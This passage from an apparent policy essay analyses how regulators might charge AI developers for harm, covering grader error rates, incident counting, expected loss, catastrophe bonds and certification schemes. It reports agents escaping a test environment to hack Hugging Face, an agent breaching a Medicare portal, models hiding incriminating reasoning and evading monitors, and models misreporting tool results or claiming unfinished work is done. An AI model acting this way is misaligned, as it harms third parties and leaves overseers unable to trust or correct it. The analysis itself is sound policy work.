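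Suppose the grader flags 0.15% of answers, detects 90% of faults and has a false-alarm rate of 0.10%. Out of 100,000 answers it flags 150, of which about 100 are harmless. The other 50 are 90% of the real faults, so there are about 56 real faults in total and the true rate is 0.056%. If the false-alarm rate is really 0.12%, only about 30 of the flagged answers are real faults and the true rate is 0.033%. Two more false alarms per 10,000 harmless answers therefore make the bill 40% smaller. An error in the detection rate matters much less here. With the false-alarm rate at 0.10%, if the grader detected 80% of faults instead of 90%, the true rate would be 0.063%, or about 13% higher.

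To measure a false-alarm rate this low directly, to within 0.01 percentage points, people would have to check about 380,000 harmless answers. Checking a sample of the flagged answers takes less work. In the first example, a third of the flagged answers are real faults, and 350 checks would establish that share to within about five percentage points, which makes the bill accurate to about 15%.

That leaves the detection rate, which depends on faults that the grader didn't flag. In the first example, the grader misses about six faults among 99,850 unflagged answers, so reviewers would have to read about 18,000 answers to find each one. Developers instead measure detection on collections of known faults, and the result depends on which faults they collect. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) reports that a grader of coding runs caught 97.6% of clear cases at the second-highest severity level,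 but only 69% of borderline ones. The two collections contained only 21 and 63 runs. If a regulator used the 97.6% figure for faults that were mostly borderline, it would undercharge by about 29%, even with no false alarms.

A refunded charge would cancel some of these errors. If the same grader raises false alarms equally often for every developer, and the agency refunds by number of answers, the false alarms add the same amount to everyone's rate and don't change the net payments. Faults that the grader misses equally often for every developer also do little damage, like an error shared by all the Swedish instruments.

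Different developers will probably have different false-alarm rates. On one OpenAI test, GPT-5.5 appeared to produce more hateful content than its predecessor because of requests to translate hateful text, which OpenAI's rules allow. OpenAI also suspected that removing personal details from conversations caused false alarms about invented facts, possibly more for one model than for another.

Suppose two developers each give a billion answers a year, and the grader flags 0.15% of each developer's answers. The false-alarm rate is 0.10% for the first developer and 0.12% for the second, perhaps because more of the second's users are translators. Both break even if the flagged rates are left uncorrected, but after correction, at $10 per fault, the first owes the second about $1.1 million.

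The error rates can also change during the year. Sandoval and Topcu (2026), in *Regime-Conditional Verification*, simulated ten waves of new harmful content passing through a safety filter. Most of the filter's mistakes were harmful answers that it let through. A count of blocked answers doesn't include these, so under a charge on flagged answers, a developer could cause more harm without paying more. Sandoval and Topcu's warning system detected all ten waves, but typically only once the new material made up about 11.5% of the traffic, roughly 200 times the 0.056% in the example above.

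### Failures too rare to sample

In a sample of 100,000 conversations, the lowest observable rate above zero is one case, or 0.001%. A fault with that true rate would be absent from 37% of such samples. Sheahan and Carroll point out that the true rate has to be about 0.003% for there to be a 95% chance of seeing the fault at least once.

Finding a fault that is half as common takes a sample about twice as large. OpenAI puts the limit of its replays at about one fault in 200,000 messages. New kinds of fault need to be more common than that to be found, because an auditor doesn't know what to look for. Williams and colleagues assumed that they would notice a new kind of fault once it had appeared ten times in their search. On that assumption, about 700,000 conversations could rule out only new faults with a rate above roughly 0.003%.

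A failure that happens once in 10 million answers has only a 10% chance of appearing in a sample of a million, but a service that gives a billion answers a day would produce 100 such failures daily. A catastrophic failure might happen once in several years, so even a regulator that graded every answer would charge the developer nothing for it until the year it happened.

Williams and colleagues suggest sampling risky conversations more heavily, then correcting the estimate for the oversampling. If a screening tool could find the 1% of traffic that contains 90% of the dangerous answers, such answers would be 90 times as common in a sample of 100,000 from that 1% as in a random sample. The limit would fall from 0.003% (about one in 33,000) to about one in 3 million. But the sample would miss the remaining 10% of dangerous answers, and old conversations may not bring out a danger that comes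 from a new ability.

There is some evidence that common faults predict rare ones, as a regulator might hope. Sheahan and Carroll's ranking of models on everyday chats put 53 of 55 pairs of models in the same order as a ranking from Petri, Anthropic's tool for provoking serious misbehaviour in invented scenarios. One explanation is that everyday and serious faults have a common cause. Another is that Petri's overall score also consists mostly of everyday faults, in which case the agreement is weak evidence about catastrophes. Sheahan and Carroll don't know which is right. Until someone finds out, a regulator can't assume that a charge on everyday faults also reflects the risk of catastrophe.

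### Adding up different faults

Counts within one category are **additive** across companies, at least if the category is defined narrowly enough for the answers in it to be about equally harmful. For example, a thousand answers that help with violent crime at one company and a thousand at another make two thousand.

The categories don't add up in the same way. If a regulator charged the same amount for every flag, four kinds of dishonesty (inventing facts, hiding uncertainty, misreporting tool results and claiming unfinished work is done) would make up 72% of the charge for GPT-5.4, and help with violent crime would make up 1%.

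Weights could correct this, but they would also determine who pays, as with benchmark scores. Between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, help with violent crime fell by about 9 cases per 100,000 answers, while misreporting of tool results rose by about 142. A charge on these two faults would rank GPT-5.4 as the more harmful model unless the regulator counted one case of help with violence as at least 16 misreported results. Most people would probably choose a weight well above 16, but other pairs of faults are much closer in severity.

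None of the 20 categories specifically covers biological weapons, cyberattacks or loss of control, the usual reasons for proposing a charge on catastrophic risk. Such cases might be counted under help with crime, where a few of them would hardly change the total.

### A meter that the developer owns

OpenAI supplied the conversations, the grader and the definitions for its study, as well as the models tested. Swedish plants also own their measuring instruments, but the law defines what they measure and an outside laboratory checks the result every year.

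Control over what counts as a violation may matter most. Sexual content was the most common kind of disallowed content for GPT-5.4, at 110 cases per 100,000 answers. If OpenAI decided to allow more of it, the rate would fall without any change in what the model writes. Some rule changes are reasonable, but a developer that pays for each violation has a financial reason to prefer looser rules. Measurements also change for innocent reasons. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the company's policies, graders and test data change over time, so older scores are generally not directly comparable with the latest ones.

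A developer could also train its model in a way that lowers the count of invented facts but not the harm. The grader counts a fact as invented if the model presents it as true after indicating in its reasoning that it isn't. If the model left such remarks out of its reasoning, it could invent just as many facts and the count would fall. Any training that rewards a low count might teach the model to do this, even if the developer didn't intend it.

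Models' reasoning already shows signs of becoming less informative. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra is less likely than its predecessor to include incriminating information in its reasoning, and that it can sometimes evade OpenAI's monitors when researchers tell it to try. It also received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as its predecessor in a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks. OpenAI's other tests suggest that the model does behave better, but the drop in flags is weaker evidence of this because the grader may also be detecting less. A charge would give developers a financial reason to let the reasoning become less informative, even though they use it to find faults. A regulator could avoid this by charging only for faults that are visible in answers and actions, but it would then miss some of the deception.

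### Conversations outside the meter

OpenAI's figures for ChatGPT cover only part of its traffic. The researchers used conversations from people who let the company use their data to improve its models. They left out temporary chats, business accounts, software that other companies build on OpenAI's models, coding agents and conversations with attached files.

These gaps may be harmless in a study of trends, but a charge would give people a reason to exploit them. Someone planning a crime already has a reason to choose a private mode. Suppose the regulator can sample 80% of a developer's traffic, and the fault rate is 0.05% in that portion and 0.20% in the rest. The true average is 0.08%, so a bill based on the sampled rate would be 37.5% too low. The developer could lower the bill further by encouraging risky users to switch to the private mode.

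The regulator could also require developers to grade private conversations. OpenAI removed identifying details automatically and published only totals, and an automated grader could do the same for private chats without anyone reading them. But to confirm that the grader was right, someone would have to read the flagged answers, including conversations about suicide, illness or a client's business. A court might more readily allow access to a few hundred randomly chosen conversations, with names removed, than to all of them.

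When people run a model with released weights on their own machines, the developer receives no record of what the model does, and users can remove the safeguards. A regulator could estimate the model's rate of faults by replaying public conversations with it, but could not calculate the total number of faults without knowing how many answers the model gives. Charging nothing would reward developers for releasing weights, while a high default charge could end free models, including those that do little harm.

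Use inside the developer's own company is easier to measure, because the company has all the records. OpenAI monitors every tool-using run of GPT-6 Astra, whether by staff or customers. In replays of earlier internal coding work, it found misbehaviour at the second-highest level of severity in 0.01% of cases for both GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5. An internal agent may have access to the company's code, security systems and unreleased models, so one fault could do far more damage than a fault in a chatbot. Internal faults would also add little to a charge per fault, since a company's own runs are likely to be a tiny share of its traffic. The regulator would need to price internal faults separately, and it would have to rely on records that only the company holds.

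## Incidents and expected losses

Compute, test scores, time horizons and fault rates are all proxies for the harm that a charge is meant to reduce. A regulator could instead charge for the harm itself, either by billing the developer for each incident after it happens or by billing every year for the **expected loss**, which is the probability of a disaster multiplied by the damage it would do.

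### Counting the breaches of 2026

Early on 19 June 2026 Australian time (18 June in the United States), an OpenAI agent researching public medical spending broke into a statistics portal belonging to Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, the country's public health insurance. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the events using emails and texts that a minister tabled in parliament. OpenAI's security team had documented the breach by 12 August, after reviewing billions of agent runs. On 10 September it emailed a Services Australia inbox for tip-offs from the public. Staff saw the email the next afternoon, and the news took nine days to reach the Prime Minister's office.

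About 55 days passed before OpenAI documented the breach, and another 29 before it told anyone in Australia. An agency that billed for each quarter's incidents a month after the quarter ended would have recorded no incidents for April to June. It could reopen the bill later, as Sweden does, but only if someone reported the breach to it.

Apparently nobody else had noticed the breach. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reports that Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said investigators would look into why the government's own systems missed it. Police records wouldn't have revealed it either. HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties* reports that the federal police told a parliamentary inquiry they had opened no investigation because nobody had formally reported a crime. According to the same article, the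 agent accessed three government websites, so even a well-informed official could have counted one incident or three.

Whether the charge counts incidents or agents matters far more in the other well-known case of that summer. According to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Agent Hacked Australian Medicare Portal, Says Report*, OpenAI disclosed in late July that many of its agents had escaped a testing environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR, which investigated the attack, reported in August that about 700 of roughly 1,200 agents took part. At $1 million per incident, OpenAI would owe $2 million for the two breaches, compared with about $701 million at $1 million per agent.

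Counting agents and counting attacks are both defensible. The agents at Hugging Face exchanged messages and attacked one victim, so calling them 700 separate failures seems wrong. But if the regulator counts attacks, a developer pays the same whether one agent misbehaves or several hundred do it together, though the latter is surely more worrying. Counting the personal records an agent opened would avoid the choice, but the Medicare breach would then count as zero, since OpenAI found no evidence that its agent had opened any.

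Damage measured in money would at least be a proper quantity. But for the Medicare breach, most of that damage would probably be the cost of the investigation, which depends on how thorough the government decides to be. Albanese called the breach unacceptable and, according to HeadTopics, also minor. Faivre and Cen doubt that a tax should cover some harms at all, such as privacy loss and discrimination.

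Counts this small also depend heavily on luck. A developer whose practices lead to four incidents a year on average will usually have between one and eight, so its bill could rise eightfold even if its behaviour stays the same. A bill based on a single flight over a leaky gas site also depends heavily on luck.

### Paying to find your own incidents

OpenAI found the Medicare breach by searching its own records. If the charge were $10 million for each reported incident, that search would have cost OpenAI another $10 million for every incident it found, while a developer that never searched would owe nothing and look safer. The refund would make this worse, because the developer that never searched would also receive a share of what OpenAI paid.

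The usual reply is that a government can punish concealment more heavily than it charges for incidents. Let F be the charge, q the chance that somebody else discovers an incident the developer has kept quiet about, and P the total the developer pays if that happens. Reporting is the cheaper choice when F is less than q × P, so the government needs

**P > F/q**

If the charge is $10 million and the chance of discovery, q, is 10%, P has to be more than $100 million. If q is 1%, P has to be more than $1 billion. The Medicare case suggests that q can be very low, since the victim didn't notice a break-in to its own portal for almost three months.

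This is a good reply when the developer knows about the incident, but a developer that hasn't looked for incidents has concealed nothing and can't be punished for concealment. The government would also have to require developers to search for incidents, and someone would have to check that they had searched properly.

Existing laws mostly cover incidents the developer knows about. The EU's AI Act requires developers of models with systemic risk to track serious incidents and report them without undue delay. The act's voluntary code of practice sets deadlines for a first report, from two days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure to 15 days for serious harm to someone's health. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act gives developers 15 days to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's emergency office, and 24 hours to alert an authority if people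 are in imminent danger of death or serious injury. These deadlines start when the developer learns of the incident or of its model's part in it, so they could have shortened the 29 days in the Medicare case but not the 55.

California's definition is also narrow. It covers deaths and injuries from stolen model weights or loss of control, harm from a catastrophic risk, and models that deceive their developers in a way that makes catastrophe materially more likely. On the published facts, the Medicare breach probably falls outside the definition.

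California's fines go up to $1 million per violation, which would support a charge of at most $100,000 per incident if the chance of discovery is 10%. The EU's fines go up to 3% of worldwide turnover, or €1.5 billion for a company with a turnover of €50 billion. At the same chance of discovery, that would support a charge of up to €150 million.

Australia had no such duty when the breach happened. OpenAI and Anthropic acknowledged to its parliament that they could choose whether to notify the victim, and said they would welcome a law, according to The Standard's *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach*. Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026) reports that in November the government published 18 recommendations from a review of the incident, but not the findings. One recommendation is to "consider mandatory,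 time-bound AI safety reporting". Albanese went further and said that a bill he plans to introduce in 2027 would make reporting mandatory.

HeadTopics adds that companies which report in time can expect some protection from penalties. This is nearly the opposite of charging for each report. Australia wants to hear about incidents so that it can respond to them, and it seems prepared to give up some money in return. A charge could similarly have a much lower rate for incidents that developers report themselves. If that rate were $1 million instead of $10 million, and the chance of discovery were 10%, P would only have to exceed $10 million. But the lower the rate, the less the charge does to prevent incidents.

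### Probability times damage

Expected loss seems like the ideal charge base. It is measured in dollars per year, has a true zero, and is additive by construction, because the expected losses from two developers' separate disasters sum to the expected loss from both. A 1 in 1,000 chance per year of causing a trillion-dollar loss gives a charge of $1 billion a year, and a 1 in 10,000 chance gives $100 million.

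Those two probabilities are hard to tell apart. If a developer's yearly chance of causing a disaster is p, the chance of getting through n developer-years without one is (1 − p)^n. To rule out a p of 1 in 1,000 with 95% confidence, the regulator has to wait until this chance drops to 5%, which takes about 3,000 developer-years without a disaster. With five developers, that is 600 years, and all of them would have to keep making equally risky models throughout.

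The regulator would learn almost nothing from a shorter wait. Five developers accumulate 50 developer-years in a decade. If each developer has a 1 in 1,000 chance of a disaster each year, there is a 95.1% chance that the decade passes without one. If the annual chance is 1 in 10,000, that figure rises to 99.5%. The regulator should therefore expect a decade without a disaster in either case, even though the charges differ by $900 million per developer per year.

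Insurers can price house fires because they see so many. *The economics of human extinction* (2026), an Australian Treasury lecture, puts the annual chance of a house fire at about 1 in 300. An insurer covering 300,000 houses would see about 1,000 fires a year and could estimate the rate to within about 6%. The lecture contrasts this with extinction risks, which are estimated from sparse evidence, models and expert judgement. Some of their probabilities may be impossible to specify by ordinary actuarial methods.

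Experts do give numerical estimates. The lecture cites a survey of 2,778 AI researchers whose median probability for human extinction or something similarly permanent and severe was 5% or 10%, depending on how the question was worded. It also cites the philosopher Toby Ord's estimate of about a 10% risk of existential catastrophe from unaligned AI over the coming century. Spread evenly over the century, Ord's figure comes to roughly 1 in 950 a year.

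But that figure covers the whole industry, and the regulator needs one for each developer to calculate its charge. If the regulator divides the risk equally among five developers with equal output, each developer's refund equals its charge. Surveys about humanity's prospects don't compare the risks from individual developers.

The size of the damage is as disputed as its probability. According to the lecture, the loss from extinction depends on whether people who would otherwise have been born count, which philosophers have not settled. The size of the loss remains uncertain even if future generations are left out. The lecture describes the economist Charles Jones's model of how much society should spend to reduce existential risk from AI. With no weight on future generations, some versions of the model justify spending 1% of GDP a year, and the baseline version justifies more than 8%.

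A refunded charge can still work despite some of this disagreement if the regulator uses one damage figure for every developer, because a mistake in that figure would apply to every developer, like an error shared by all the Swedish instruments. But differences in probability between developers decide who pays, and nobody can determine those differences from the incident record.

### When the developer is an optimist

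A regulator might try to avoid the forecast by waiting for the damage and charging the developer for all of it. The developer would then have to estimate the probability of damage, with its own money at stake. Economists call a charge equal to the harm done to others Pigouvian, and the argument for charging afterwards is good as long as everybody agrees about the risk.

*Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles, 2025) models one developer's decision to release a potentially harmful AI product, with N households and two periods. In the first period, the developer can release the product to everyone or try it on a limited number of users, which may reveal how harmful it is. In the second, it releases the product widely or withdraws it. Each user's licence causes an expected harm of h to each household and to the developer. If a licence is worth u to its user, society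 gains from a release when u is greater than (N + 1)h. With no charge, the developer considers only its own share of the harm and releases whenever u is greater than h.

A charge on realised damage makes the developer pay for the harm to the other N households. If it shares society's estimate of h, it now expects to bear (N + 1)h and makes the right decision. If it expects less harm, it also expects a smaller bill, and a developer that is certain its product is harmless ignores the charge.

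Suppose a model is worth $500 million a year to its users, and the developer collects all of that in sales. The regulator thinks the model has a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of causing a trillion-dollar loss, so it puts the expected damage at $1 billion a year and wants the model withdrawn. The developer thinks the chance is 1 in 10,000, so it expects to pay $100 million a year and releases the model.

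Charging in advance for the regulator's estimate solves the problem in this example. The developer faces a bill of $1 billion whatever it believes, so it withdraws the model. In Guerreiro and colleagues' model, an advance charge can get the final decision on release right even when the regulator doesn't know the developer's beliefs, but it distorts the earlier decision about testing. An optimistic developer expects the test to lead to a profitable release, so it values testing more than society does and tries the product on too many people. To correct this, the regulator would have to adjust the charge to the developer's optimism. Asking developers what they believe wouldn't help, because pessimists would get a lower charge and every developer would claim to be one. A single rate fits only the average developer, so some would test too widely and others not widely enough.

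Guerreiro and colleagues conclude that the regulator should use rules. The regulator limits the number of people in the test, looks at the results, and then approves or bans the product. They note that a charge could achieve the same result if it confiscated the revenue of any developer that departed from the efficient numbers, but such a charge would in effect be a rule enforced through the tax system.

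The assumption that developers are more optimistic than society isn't always true of their leaders. According to *Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms* (Friedman, 2025), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, puts the risk of an AI-caused catastrophe between 10% and 25%. But one optimistic developer may be enough for a model to be released, even if four others withhold theirs because they fear the cost.

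The economic model assumes that the regulator has a forecast of the harm and can act on it without challenge from developers. In practice, a developer charged $1 billion would ask how the regulator arrived at a probability of 1 in 1,000. Approval also requires a forecast, but a less precise one. In the example, the regulator only has to decide whether the probability is above or below 1 in 2,000, the point at which the expected damage equals the AI model's $500 million value. Estimates of 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 500 lead to the same decision, but the resulting charges differ by $1 billion.

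### Losses that no company can pay

A second weakness of charging after the damage is that a company can't pay more than it has. Guerreiro and colleagues represent this by capping the charge at the developer's sales for the period. In the example, a developer that fully accepts the 1 in 1,000 estimate then expects to pay $500,000 a year, one thousandth of its $500 million in sales, for a risk that costs everyone else $1 billion. In their model, charging for realised damage therefore fails even when everybody agrees about the risk, while approval still works.

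Real companies have more than one year's sales to lose, but still far too little to pay for a catastrophe. Friedman cites an estimate that the coronavirus pandemic cost the United States $16 trillion. He proposes that if one AI developer causes a catastrophe it can't pay for, the others should cover the rest in proportion to their riskiness. Each developer would then have a reason to watch its rivals, and developers may be better than any regulator at spotting a reckless competitor.

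Friedman's plan is close to the reverse of a refund. If a developer paid $300 billion into a refunded charge after a catastrophe, the money would go to AI companies, not the victims. Under Friedman's plan, the victims would get the $300 billion. If the damage came to $1 trillion, the other developers would pay them the remaining $700 billion.

The plan requires knowing only how risky developers are compared with each other, not the probability of a catastrophe. Friedman suggests approximating this relative risk with a formula that includes compute, the number of parameters and revenue from AI. But these are mostly measures of size, so spending on safeguards would not lower a developer's share, just as it would not lower a charge on compute.

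He takes seriously the objection that companies will be more careless if others help pay for the harm they cause. His main answer is that the others should pay only after the responsible company has run out of money. He also admits that bankrupting a developer could be a mistake, for example if it was close to an important advance in safety. The plan also depends on courts finding developers liable, since otherwise there are no damages to share.

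### Asking investors for the probability

If officials can't estimate the probability, insurers might be able to, because they lose money when their forecasts are wrong. A regulator could in principle infer the risk from the premiums they charge.

Catastrophic AI risk doesn't yet have an insurance premium that a regulator could use as a measure. *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable*, a commentary published by AI Frontiers in January 2026, states that the market can't currently provide liability insurance for this risk. Insurers have no stable record of losses to set prices from, and one event could exceed the capital of any single insurer and strain the companies that insure insurers. The commentary suggests that ordinary insurance may be enough for harms such as copyright infringement. If so, a regulator would have market prices only for the harms that least need a new charge.

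The commentary proposes **catastrophe bonds**, which already cover hurricanes and earthquakes. The developer sets up a separate legal entity, and investors put money into it. Each year the developer pays them a coupon, a percentage of their investment. If a catastrophe fits the bond's definition, the entity pays out some or all of the money, and the investors lose that amount.

Investors want a return of more than their expected loss, because they could lose everything in one bad year. If x is the expected loss as a share of the money invested and m is a risk multiple, the commentary sets the coupon at x + m × x. It assumes an expected loss of 2% and a multiple of 4 to 6, which gives a coupon of 10% to 14%. These figures are the proposal's assumptions, not traded prices.

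To estimate expected loss from the bond, a regulator would divide its coupon by 1 + m, where m is the multiple. Past catastrophe bonds have had multiples of roughly 2 to 5. A coupon of 12% implies an expected loss of 4% at a multiple of 2 and 2% at a multiple of 5, so assuming a multiple of 2 instead of 5 would double the charge. The multiple for AI is especially hard to guess because an AI catastrophe would probably also lower the price of AI companies' shares, and investors who hold those shares will want extra compensation for the risk of losing on both at once.

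The commentary estimates that five developers paying about $10 million a year each could support bonds worth $350 million to $500 million in total. Investors in a $500 million bond lose the same $500 million whether the damage is $1 billion or $1 trillion, so the coupon does not measure how far damage could exceed that amount. They also have no reason to ask for compensation for the risk of human extinction, because they would not be alive to bear the loss.

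Small bonds would be easy to manipulate once a large charge depended on them. Suppose a developer has a $100 million bond, and the regulator multiplies the probability implied by its coupon by $1 trillion. Lowering that probability by a tenth of a percentage point saves the developer $1 billion a year before the refund. The developer could arrange for friendly investors to buy the whole bond at a very low coupon, compensate them generously, and still save far more than it spent.

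Defining a catastrophe raises the same difficulties as counting incidents. If the bond pays out when a court awards damages, the definition is accurate but takes a long time to apply. A measurable event, such as an AI taking control of more than a certain amount of resources, is quicker to establish, but someone has to choose an event that reliably signals a catastrophe. The bond could also pay out when AI losses across the industry pass a set total. Nobody would then have to decide which company was responsible, but because the bond doesn't distinguish between companies, its price can't be used to judge any one developer.

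The commentary proposes adding a surcharge to the coupon, based on an index of each developer's safety practices, to separate safe developers from risky ones. Organizations such as METR would supply the evaluations behind the index, so the surcharge would repeat any faults in those evaluations and give regulators no new information. Developers would also have to publish their risk data and accept audits before anyone would buy the bonds. This is a better idea, because investors could then form their own opinions. The commentary argues that if nobody buys at a plausible price, the risk may be higher than developers or regulators have assumed. That may be so, but investors also avoid bonds whose terms they don't understand.

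### Building the estimate from parts

A quantitative risk model breaks a disaster into steps and estimates each one separately. For attacks that criminals carry out with a developer's model, it might multiply four numbers:

- 200 groups a year try to use the model for a serious attack
- the safeguards fail to stop 5% of them
- 1% of those groups succeed because of the model's help
- each success does $10 billion of damage

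The expected loss is 200 × 0.05 × 0.01 × $10 billion, or $1 billion a year.

Each of these figures would be uncertain, and multiplying them compounds the uncertainty. Suppose the modellers are 95% confident that each figure is right to within a factor of three. If the errors are independent, the product is right to within a factor of nine, so the charge could reasonably be anything from about $110 million to $9 billion. If one panel of experts supplied all four figures and was consistently too optimistic or too pessimistic, the error could reach a factor of 81.

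Even so, this kind of model suits a refunded charge better than a survey or a bond does. A developer can see from the model's parts what to improve. If the developer halves the share of attackers who get past its safeguards, its charge before the refund also halves. Some of the worst guesses, such as the damage per attack, may be the same for all developers and so wouldn't change who pays. The regulator has to know fairly accurately how developers differ, mainly in how many attackers they attract and how often their safeguards fail. Testers can measure how often safeguards fail, at least for AI models that behave the same way in tests as in use.

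The model can include only disasters that somebody has thought of. The Treasury lecture warns that some of the most serious dangers may be failures nobody has identified yet, and notes that a century ago no one worried about nuclear weapons or climate change. A developer that created a new kind of danger would pay nothing for it until the modellers added it to the model.

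## What it would take to build a chargeable AI measure

A charge could start with one narrow kind of ordinary fault, because regulators can count such faults in live use but can't measure a disaster that has never happened. Pollution regulators have long had to deal with missing meters, compromised auditors and harms that can't be added together, and some of their methods may carry over to AI.

### An illustrative charge

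The following scheme is an invented illustration with round numbers. The regulator charges for one kind of event, in which an AI agent deletes, sends, buys or publishes something without its user's permission. An automated grader searches a random sample of each developer's conversations and agent runs for these events, and a human reviewer confirms each one from the record. Each conversation counts as at most one event, however many files the agent deletes. Reviewers look only at what the model did, so a developer can't lower its bill by making the model's reasoning less informative.

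The charge base is the number of conversations multiplied by the measured rate. A developer that doesn't meter pays at a default rate of 100 events per million conversations. Developers A, B and C each handle a billion conversations, and the price is $100 per event. A measures 10 events per million, B measures 30 and C doesn't meter.

A pays in $1 million, B $3 million and C $10 million. Each handles a third of the conversations, so each gets back a third of the $14 million, or about $4.67 million. If C starts metering and finds 50 events per million, it pays in $5 million, the pot shrinks to $9 million and everyone gets back $3 million:

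| Developer | True rate per million | Net result if C doesn't meter | Net result if C meters |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | receives $3.67 million | receives $2 million |
| B | 30 | receives $1.67 million | breaks even |
| C | 50 | pays $5.33 million | pays $2 million |

Metering is therefore worth $3.33 million a year to C. Its charge falls by $5 million, but the pot shrinks by the same amount, so C's one-third share of the refund falls by $1.67 million. Metering also gives C a reason to improve its model. On the default, C would pay for 100 events per million even if it halved its real rate, but once it meters, each event it prevents saves it about $67.

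A and B each lose $1.67 million when C starts metering, so they would have a reason to keep a good grader to themselves and to lobby for a high default.

The default must also exceed the true rate. If C's true rate were 150 events per million, it would save $3.33 million by refusing to meter. Nobody has reliable rates for this kind of event at every developer, so the regulator would have to guess high, perhaps after a trial year in which it measured rates without charging.

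A sample of 10 million conversations from A would contain about 100 events, which gives a margin of error of about 20%, or $200,000 on a charge of $1 million. The margins for B and C would be about 11% and 9%. If one in three of the grader's flags is a real event, reviewers would have to check about 2,700 flags across the three developers. At 20 minutes each, the review would take about 900 hours, which is manageable.

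A developer could pad its count of conversations, just as it could pad tokens. If A's software splits every conversation in two, A still has 10,000 events, but its share of all conversations rises to half. With C on the default, A's refund would rise from $4.67 million to $7 million. Billing records would help check paid use, although a subscriber often pays the same for one conversation as for a hundred.

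### Charging for usage and crediting safeguards

C's default charge, which works out at one cent per conversation, is a tax on usage based on a guess about how much harm comes with it. Eskeland and Devarajan, in *Taxing bads by taxing goods*, call this kind of charge presumptive. They argue that a tax on output or on a polluting input can have much of the effect of an emission fee if the government combines the tax with measures that cut emissions per unit.

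In *A Presumptive Pigovian Tax*, Eskeland (1994) analysed such a combination for Mexico City. Requirements for cleaner cars and fuels would cut the pollution from each trip, and a petrol tax would discourage some trips. He estimated that the same reduction in emissions would cost 24% more without the tax.

A regulator could adapt this by charging a cent per conversation and giving a credit for safeguards that a laboratory has tested. Suppose A installs a tool that blocks 60% of unauthorized actions in the laboratory's tests. A then pays 0.4 cents per conversation, or $4 million, while B and C pay $10 million each. Each gets back $8 million, so A gains $4 million and the others lose $2 million each.

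The refund removes the part of the policy that corresponds to the petrol tax. If all three developers paid a cent per conversation and got the money back in proportion to conversations, each would get back exactly what it paid, so none would have a reason to limit usage and only the credits would change a developer's net payment.

The scheme depends on how well the laboratory test predicts real use. If attackers or unusual tasks get past the tool more often than the test suggests, the test will understate the risk, as official figures for plug-in hybrids understated their emissions. Credits for several safeguards are also hard to combine. Two tools that each stop half of all bad actions will together stop three-quarters of them if they fail independently, but only half if they catch the same ones. A regulator that assumed independence in the second case would charge the developer half the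 correct amount.

The main attraction of a presumptive charge is that it costs little to run. *Taxing Bads by Taxing Goods* (1995), an earlier chapter by Eskeland and Devarajan, argues that indirect policies save scarce monitoring capacity but generally leave room for improvement. For AI, a credit scheme might be a reasonable first stage while graders and auditors are still unreliable.

### Making it worthwhile to meter

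Whether a regulator can bill a polluter for its own emissions depends partly on the cost of measuring them. In *Regulating pollution with endogenous monitoring*, Millock, Sunding and Zilberman (2002) treat the number of metered polluters as something policy can change. They propose different taxes for polluters with and without a monitoring device, and work out when it is best for all, some or none of them to have one.

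A later paper, *Investment Policy for New Environmental Monitoring Technologies to Manage Stock Externalities* (Millock, Xabadia and Zilberman, 2009), studies how this choice develops over time. Each polluter either pays a fixed fee or installs a meter and pays tax on its actual emissions. The paper identifies the conditions under which polluters adopt meters voluntarily.

Sweden's high default gave boiler plants a reason to measure their emissions, and the refund added to it. Sterner (2011) points out in *NOx Abatement, REP Experience in Sweden* that clean plants have to measure to collect the refund. He adds that engineers couldn't calculate in advance how a change to a boiler would affect its nitrogen oxides, so they had to try it and measure the result. AI developers also often can't predict how a change in training will affect rare faults, so a way to measure them might be useful even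 without the charge.

Unless small developers are treated differently, the charge would protect companies that are already big, because metering would be too expensive for small ones. Suppose metering costs $2 million a year, and a start-up handles 20 million conversations. Its default charge is $200,000, so it wouldn't buy the meter even if its model caused no events. If the other developers average 30 events per million conversations, the start-up gets back about $60,000 and pays a net $140,000, most of it to much larger companies. Sweden avoided this problem by leaving small boilers out of its scheme. A regulator could do the same with small AI developers, or it could let them share a grader run by their cloud company.

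### Certification against a moving default

A fixed default requires the regulator to guess how high rates could be. Hemous, Cicala and Olsen (2022), in *Adverse Selection as a Policy Instrument*, propose a default that adjusts itself, for cases where the government knows total pollution but not who caused it. Each firm can either certify its emissions and pay tax on them, or pay a tax on its output based on the average emissions of firms that haven't certified.

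Suppose the regulator knows only that the same three developers caused 90,000 events in total. If none of them is certified, each pays for the average of 30 events per million, or $3 million. A has a true rate of 10, so it certifies and saves $2 million. The other 80,000 events come from B and C, so their default rate rises to 40 per million. B's true rate is 30, so it certifies too. C then pays for the remaining 50,000 events, which is the number it caused.

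Economists call this process unravelling. When the cleanest firm leaves the group, the remaining firms look worse on average, which gives the next cleanest firm a reason to leave. In this example, unravelling produces the same net payments as full metering. The refund doesn't weaken the incentive to certify, because the default always brings the total charge to $9 million and each refund stays at $3 million.

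C gains nothing by certifying when it is the last one left uncertified, because it pays for its true rate either way. Adding a mark-up to the average would give C a reason to certify. The draft rules for the EU's carbon charge on imports, which Hemous and colleagues cite, set default values at average emissions plus a mark-up. With a 10% mark-up, C would save about $333,000 after the refund by certifying.

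Certification costs can stop the process early. If certification costs $1.5 million, A still certifies because it would save $2 million, but B stays out because it would save only $1 million. B and C then both pay for 40 events per million, so B overpays by $1 million and C underpays by the same amount.

Hemous and colleagues estimate that better targeting could bring large gains for methane in the Permian basin, an oil and gas region in Texas and New Mexico. In their model, a tax on production cuts emissions by about 4%, while a tax on emissions cuts them by 80%. They think sites there would probably keep opting in to certification until nearly all took part. But these are simulations, and people don't always opt in when it would pay.

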